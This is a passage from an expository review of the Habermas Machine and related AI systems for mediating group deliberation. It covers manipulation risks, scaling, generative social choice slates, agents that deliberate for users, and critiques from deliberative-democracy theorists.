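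It applies most directly to the second election, in which participants rank the finalists themselves. In the simulated election they submit an opinion instead of a ballot, but they can still misrepresent their views. Someone who mildly prefers to keep the voting age at 18 might write that any reduction would be intolerable. The exaggeration would not give that person's ballot extra weight, but the generative model also uses the opinion to write drafts, which may then concede more to that person.

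Members of a group cannot see one another's opinions, so it is hard for them to plan a precise manipulation. Tessler and colleagues expect that some people could still learn what works by using the system repeatedly, and they want researchers to test this by trying to manipulate it. We can learn little about manipulation from the existing experiments because no public decision depended on them, and participants have much more reason to exaggerate when the group's statement will become law. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish democratic processes that only inform an authority from those whose results bind it, and they list robustness to adversarial behaviour among the qualities a process needs before it receives more power.

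### Larger groups

In 2022, the model's limited input length was one reason for keeping groups to four or five people. According to Tessler and colleagues, the longest inputs that leading models could accept had grown about a thousandfold by 2025, so this obstacle is disappearing. They are more concerned that statements written to win endorsement from thousands of people would be short, bland and uninformative. It would also be hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions contains one that no participant expressed.

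The proposed remedy is to merge small groups in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table. It would then look for common ground among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level and see where a point was added or dropped.

Tessler and colleagues present this as a direction for research. One risk, as in indirect elections, is that a minority view could win. Suppose each stage merely adopted the majority's position. A view with six supporters at each of six tables, in each of six clusters, would win at every level with the support of only 216 people out of 1,000. The real machine writes compromises, so the distortion would probably be smaller, by an amount that depends on whether each table's statement preserves its disagreements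 or obscures them.

### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) handles a divided population differently, by using a language model to produce a slate of several statements instead of a single text. Each statement represents a different part of the population, so with 100 people and five statements, each should represent 20 people. The method looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, adds it to the slate, sets those 20 aside, and repeats the search among the rest.

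The researchers prove that this satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Each person is assigned one statement, and each statement is assigned to the same number of people. In a population of 100, the slate fails the condition if 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, say "excellent", while all of them rate their own assigned statement below it. The other statement can be any that a person could write, even if the model never produced it. A group of 20 like-minded people therefore cannot go entirely unrepresented, whereas the Habermas Machine offers no such guarantee to a minority of any size.

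However, the proof assumes that the language model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. When Fish and colleagues tested its predictions about abortion policy, the model put 86.7% of pairs of ratings in the right order. It had a lot of information about participants, who had spent a median of 26 minutes on a survey and rated several example statements, whereas members of a Habermas Machine group write for only five minutes.

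To test the whole method, Fish and colleagues generated a slate of five statements from the views of 100 US residents and showed it to 100 others. Of these, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt. The full method was therefore only slightly better on this measure. Its clearer advantage is that it gives designers a definite standard to check. For important decisions, the researchers propose that participants also vote on statements written by other participants, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if this vote does not reveal a large enough group that the slate fails to represent.

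A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), replaces the assumption of perfect answers with a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. It also limits the total length of the slate and divides the space in proportion to support. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the majority's view receives nine-tenths of the words, because two statements of equal length would give a misleading picture. The paper's system did better than four alternatives on drug reviews and proposals for improving a city, but a language model supplied the ratings, so the evaluation does not show that real people would feel better represented.

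A slate shows the range of views better than a group statement does, and it is more informative than a plain list of positions because it also shows roughly how many people hold each one. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement, so a parliament that received five well-written statements about the voting age would still have to choose an age.

### Replacing people with predictions

In the Habermas Machine, predictions stand in for participants during one step, and the participants vote afterwards. Some newer systems replace participants throughout the deliberation. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and records their views. The agent can join deliberations in the user's absence, write an opinion, propose group statements and rank those of other agents. The Schulze method determines the winning statement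 from the rankings.

When the researchers analysed the site, it had collected 2,404 opinions from 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (identical texts would score 1). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer records of a user's views did not make the opinions more distinctive. The researchers suspect that the language model filled gaps in the information about a user with assumptions about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't.

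Users could correct anything their agent had written, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents ran on the site revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. One proposed safeguard against bad predictions in the Habermas Machine similarly lets participants inspect and correct them, but it may not achieve much unless the procedure asks people to do so.

Low and colleagues also found some support for the worry about bland statements. They compared ten methods of producing a group statement, and the methods that best matched the agents' views tended to produce statements that were less specific about what anyone should do. The site's own procedure, with the Schulze method, ranked as the most representative. However, language models made these judgments, and the two models used gave considerably different estimates of the procedure's advantage.

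Simulated groups may also agree more readily than real ones. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created an AI agent for each participant, gave it that person's initial answer, and let the agents discuss the puzzle. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The simulated versions of these groups fully agreed 85.2% of the time with the model in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% of the time in its reasoning mode. The simulated groups could also agree on a wrong answer, as 74% of the reasoning-mode groups did when Shao disguised the familiar puzzle with new words.

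Agents can converge on a logic puzzle's correct solution, but a question about values has no such solution. In an additional test, with 20 people discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring, the simulated groups converged less than the human ones. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that simulations always exaggerate consensus. The Habermas Machine does not simulate a discussion, so neither finding measures its errors directly. Its participants can also vote down a compromise that the model wrongly predicted they would like. When agents supply both the opinions and the votes, such errors are corrected only if users go back and check.

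## Objections from theorists of deliberative democracy

Most political theorists who criticize the Habermas Machine doubt that a session with it counts as deliberation at all. They would still doubt this if the system predicted everyone's vote correctly, although better predictions would answer many of the technical worries about it.

### Reasons that pass only through the machine

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, says participants act only four times in a session, writing twice and evaluating drafts twice, alone each time. Nobody defends a view to another member or hears one defended. Palomo Hernández argues that when people change their minds, the cause must be a text the machine put forward because it predicted they would find it acceptable, rather than an exchange of arguments between equals. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism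 Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call this "deliberation without citizens".

That phrase goes too far. Most participants gave reasons for their positions, and their critiques improved the statements. Reasons reach the other members in the machine's paraphrase, but the procedure gives members no way to answer them. If a statement mentions the worry that 16-year-olds have too little experience to vote, a supporter of lowering the voting age can't ask what kind of experience matters, and the person who raised the worry never has to explain.

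This is more serious because the system selects statements using a reward model trained on people's rankings, which don't record why someone put a statement first. A statement may rank first because it convinced its readers or because it avoided the point they would have objected to, and both count equally as successes in training.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine takes people's preferences as given and maximises their satisfaction, as a utilitarian would. This objection fits the 2022 predecessor better than the current system, which doesn't add up satisfaction scores. But the broader complaint still holds, because deliberation should let people reconsider together what they want, and the machine's users reconsider alone.

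In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra defends the friction that private mediation removes. Sætra argues that disagreements and emotional responses help people understand the values behind a position, and thinks the most meaningful democratic work happens in that friction.

Tessler and colleagues reply that privacy also reduces social pressure. In surveys after the sessions, participants said they usually felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often learned about other viewpoints. This is fairly good evidence against Palomo Hernández's description of the result as an "imposition", but weaker evidence of deliberation, because people can learn that others hold a view without ever testing it.

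Tessler and colleagues also cite a study of Stanford's online platform, where participants rated AI-moderated discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones. But those participants talked to each other, so the study supports a different use of AI from the Habermas Machine.

The researchers concede that private mediation does little for personal ties, but suggest that how much this matters depends on the purpose. Resolving a conflict may require trust, whereas a body that only needs an agreed text might manage without it. But a policy that everyone supports in principle may still fail if people don't trust one another to carry it out. The researchers also propose that a human facilitator could have the machine draft a statement, edit it and take it to a group that meets and talks. This would meet much of the objection, but the 2024 experiments did not test it.

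### What agreement means in Habermas's theory

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas argues that anyone who makes a serious statement invites listeners to question whether it is true, whether it is right by the norms they share, and whether the speaker means it. In communicative action, people coordinate what they do by accepting each other's statements as meeting these tests, and speakers must be ready to give reasons when someone challenges them. In strategic action, a speaker tries to get a particular response by any means that works. The same sentence can be used in either kind of action. A campaigner who says that votes at 16 would raise turnout may be prepared to defend the claim, or may have chosen it because it does well in focus groups.

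Oleart and Palomo Hernández dispute the DeepMind researchers' reading of Habermas's theory as a promise that ideal deliberation produces agreement. They write that Habermas understands consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, rather than as the goal of deliberation. This wording is compressed, since people cannot have reached a consensus before they start talking. Palomo Hernández explains more clearly that participants must be open to reaching agreement, though they may never reach it. Without that openness, they are only trying to impose a position, which is strategic action.

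Palomo Hernández supports this reading with a 2022 essay in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" and presents political disputes as a way to improve our beliefs. Any outcome must therefore remain open to challenge, because even careful deliberation can get things wrong, and people must also be able to challenge the procedure itself.

The critics are right about the main point, but the researchers' reading has some basis. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises Habermas's discourse ethics as holding that a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Agreement under ideal conditions therefore matters to Habermas as a test of whether a norm deserves acceptance, but his theory does not support making agreement a target. Endorsement is informative when it results from good reasons, and a system that selects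 texts for endorsement can increase it without improving anyone's reasons.

The Habermas Machine's selection step resembles strategic action, because it favours wording for its predicted effect on the reader. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents in Habermas's sense, since they adapt to what users write without reflecting on the norms that guide them. That alone would not disqualify a mediator, since ballot boxes aren't communicative agents either and are still useful to democracies. The more important objection is that the private format gives the people who use the machine little opportunity to act communicatively towards one another.

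In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, the philosopher Alessandro Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has three concerns about a machine that generates consensus: the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and the conception of rationality implicit in it.

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas distinguishes consensus from compromise. People who reach a consensus accept the result for the same reasons, while the parties to a compromise may each have their own. Suppose a statement proposes a review of the voting age in five years. A supporter of votes at 16 may endorse it because it could lead to reform, and an opponent because it delays reform. Their ratings would look the same as those of two people who had convinced each other. Members can accept common ground, as Tessler and colleagues now define it, without believing it. This makes it closer to compromise,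 and a more modest aim than the machine's name suggests.

The other two concerns also clearly bear on the procedure. Habermas's test covers everyone a norm affects, but the machine uses the opinions of group members only. It also rates statements by predicted endorsement, which is a poor substitute for their ability to withstand criticism.

### Conflict that agreement may hide

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that conflict is a permanent part of politics. On this "agonistic" view, democratic institutions should let opponents confront each other as legitimate adversaries rather than try to dissolve their differences. Oleart and Palomo Hernández want an agonistic public sphere, where parties, trade unions and social movements bring conflicts into the open. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine leaves no room for a group to discover that its members' positions are irreconcilable,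 because a session without an agreement would count as a failure.

In reply, Tessler and colleagues say that common ground can include a clear account of a disagreement. A statement might report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for a vote or a negotiation. They cite Mouffe in support of recording legitimate differences. However, they describe the statements in the 2024 experiments as expressing shared values in the form "We believe...". A frank account of a dispute can win only if members rank it above drafts that play the dispute down. A ranked vote also produces a winner even when everyone dislikes all the drafts. The endorsement ratings would reveal this problem, but members cannot express it on the ballot. Adding a "none of these" option would be a simple improvement.

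Zaghouani proposes a more thorough redesign, in which every draft must contain a line that names the unresolved conflicts of value. The system would choose among drafts with the formula

score = *α* · endorsement + *β* · coverage + *γ* · diversity − *δ* · erasure

Coverage measures how well a draft represents each cluster of opinions, diversity gives extra weight to minority clusters, and erasure measures how much the draft omits important critiques. Participants could also see which contributions had probably influenced a clause and challenge any clause that misrepresented them. To check such a link, the software would rewrite the clause without the contribution and compare the two versions.

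This is a blueprint, and Zaghouani reports no trial of it. The four weights would determine how much endorsement a group gives up for a fuller record of its conflicts, so the old dispute over that trade-off would become a dispute over how to set the weights. Zaghouani recommends that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on acceptable ranges before starting.

Palomo Hernández also objects to leaving the choice of questions to a language model and the researchers who vetted its output. A search for "potentially divisive" questions misses matters that everyone seems to agree on but that a community might want to reopen. Palomo Hernández grants that writing the questions isn't strictly part of the machine and that a group could supply its own. The objection would therefore apply to public use only if the operator controlled the agenda.

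### The company behind the mediator

Palomo Hernández suspects that the research works as marketing for Google, because a socially useful application makes AI seem less risky and so weakens the demand for regulation. Oleart and Palomo Hernández say that technology companies use such products to "citizenwash" their pursuit of profit. They offer no direct evidence of Google's motives, and they report that the designers do not intend to use the machine publicly.

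Whatever their motives, the operators of a mediator control its training data, safety filters and voting rule, and participants cannot see most of these choices being applied. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and deploy such a system. Others can use their public data to build an alternative, but this does little to address the concentrated ownership of AI that worries Oleart and Palomo Hernández.

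An operator's influence would be greatest when participants believed the machine was neutral. Sætra warns that people who see its statements as impartial may examine them less critically. Cohen and Kugelberg raised a similar worry in their letter to *Science*.

### From the small group to politics at large

A good discussion among five people does little by itself for the rest of the country. Sætra points out that many theorists now judge deliberation by its contribution to the whole political system rather than one forum at a time. Palomo Hernández applies this to the hope of scaling up, arguing that adding thousands of separate participants achieves little unless the process is connected to the organisations that carry opinions into politics. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik titled their commentary *Public opinion alone won't save democracy*; it appeared in the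 same issue of *Science* as the 2024 article.

Much of this disagreement is about what prevents governments from serving their citizens. Tessler and colleagues argue that many public bodies lack information about the range of people's views, and that a machine could supply it. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think a lack of power matters more, because some groups have no strong organisations to press their case and a better summary of their opinions won't give them any.

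They also describe how technology can distract from such questions. They observed a 2023 European Citizens' Panel on virtual worlds, where the organisers gave participants headsets and avatars for an online session. The session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call, and the equipment created new obstacles for older and less technically confident members. They considered the panel's final recommendations very friendly to business. One panel is not enough evidence that technology usually has this effect, but it is a useful warning against judging a forum by its tools.

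It is also unclear how much deliberation benefits people who do not take part. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that taking part probably matters more than hearing about other people's deliberation, which may have little effect on polarised issues and sometimes backfires. If so, publishing a group statement will persuade few outsiders, which is a good reason to include many more people, as Tessler and colleagues hope to do. But the benefits described in that paper come from moderated discussions among people with different views, and the Habermas Machine leaves out these discussions.

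Including more people also depends on their willingness to take part. The representative German survey mentioned earlier, from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (2025), measured how AI affects that willingness. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or aggregating opinions, with three attributed at random to AI and three to humans. Respondents were willing to take part in 47.4% of cases with human facilitation and 40.0% with AI. They expected good deliberation in 56.9% of cases with humans and 47.5% with AI. Of the 761 people who rejected AI facilitation at least once, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI and 13% preferred dealing with humans.

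The size of the difference depended on people's attitudes to AI, while attitudes to technology in general had no detectable effect. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore warn of a new "deliberative divide". An assembly could match the population in age, gender and education and still contain too few people who distrust AI, which would be a particular problem if it were discussing AI regulation. The survey measured stated intentions, so the gap in actual attendance could be larger or smaller.

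Tessler and colleagues discuss this reluctance as algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's results even when they are better than a human's. They hope to reduce it with clear explanations and evidence of good performance. This might reassure people who doubt the machine's competence, but it would not help with those who think a person should do the job.

### Whether endorsement shows that people deliberated

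Participants preferred the machine's statements, and their views moved closer together. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) argues that these results don't show whether anyone deliberated. The participants may have worked through each other's reasons, or the model may have found wording that was acceptable enough to everyone. Since either would produce high rankings, Flechtner calls the 2024 result "underdetermined", but doesn't claim that it is wrong.

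Flechtner's proposed remedy is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after deliberating, participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of people *i* and *j*, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the considerations correlate (*c*ᵢⱼ) and how closely their policy rankings do (*p*ᵢⱼ). With *m* pairs in the group, the index is

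DRI = 1 − (2/*m*) · Σ |*c*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢⱼ|

If two people's views on the considerations correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.2, the index for their group is −0.2. If both correlations are −0.5, the index is 1, the highest possible score, because the two people disagree about the policies to the same degree that they disagree about the considerations behind them. The index therefore rewards consistent reasoning across the group and doesn't require agreement.

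Flechtner applied the index to groups of five AI agents, with no human participants. He or she tested 11 configurations of models from late 2025 on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies under three conditions, one of them without discussion. Each combination was run five times, for a total of 1,980 runs. The table compares the AI groups with human ones.

| Measure | Human groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
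| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Change in DRI | +0.099 | +0.029 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

The AI agents discussed the topics about as respectfully as people do and justified their views about as much. Their reasoning became only slightly more consistent, as measured by the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) in the condition with the most detailed instructions. The DRI rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. These results for single topics are only suggestive. In a pilot with 60 runs, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints drawn from real assembly members. This made the agents' initial views more diverse than those of human participants, but the DRI did not improve.

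These figures have little direct bearing on the Habermas Machine, which takes its opinions from people and so doesn't depend on AI agents for diversity. They are stronger evidence against systems in which agents deliberate on their users' behalf. They still matter for the Habermas Machine because they show that a process can produce fluent, balanced and well-justified text while integrating hardly any differing views. High ratings for the quality of a group statement are therefore poor evidence that its readers deliberated.

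Flechtner also suggests that the machine's predictions are doubtful because language models struggle to produce coherent rankings of their own. This argument is weaker, since the machine's reward model was trained on human rankings for this task, and the participants themselves vote on the final candidates.

A direct test would give the DRI questionnaire to groups that use the machine and to groups that talk face to face. This would leave some questions open because, as Flechtner acknowledges, the index does not measure power or recognition. Flechtner also notes that theorists who see democracy mainly as the fair aggregation of preferences might judge such systems differently. For them, a statement that people freely rank first is much of what a mediator should deliver, so the objection is much weaker.

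Endorsement also doesn't show that a statement is true. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their design did not address the quality of information, so a group could agree on a factual mistake. They suggest an AI adviser that draws on vetted sources, but warn that it could silence minority views or lead people to a predetermined conclusion.

Their most general reply is that the machine produces proposals, which people can still criticise, change or reject. Flechtner would accept language models in such a supporting role, as long as people keep the authority to decide what counts as a good reason. Keeping that authority may be harder when a decision is urgent and a polished text has already been presented as the group's view. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes, and whether trust in the machine could survive a political fight.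 Their experiments cannot answer either question, because nothing depended on the outcome.
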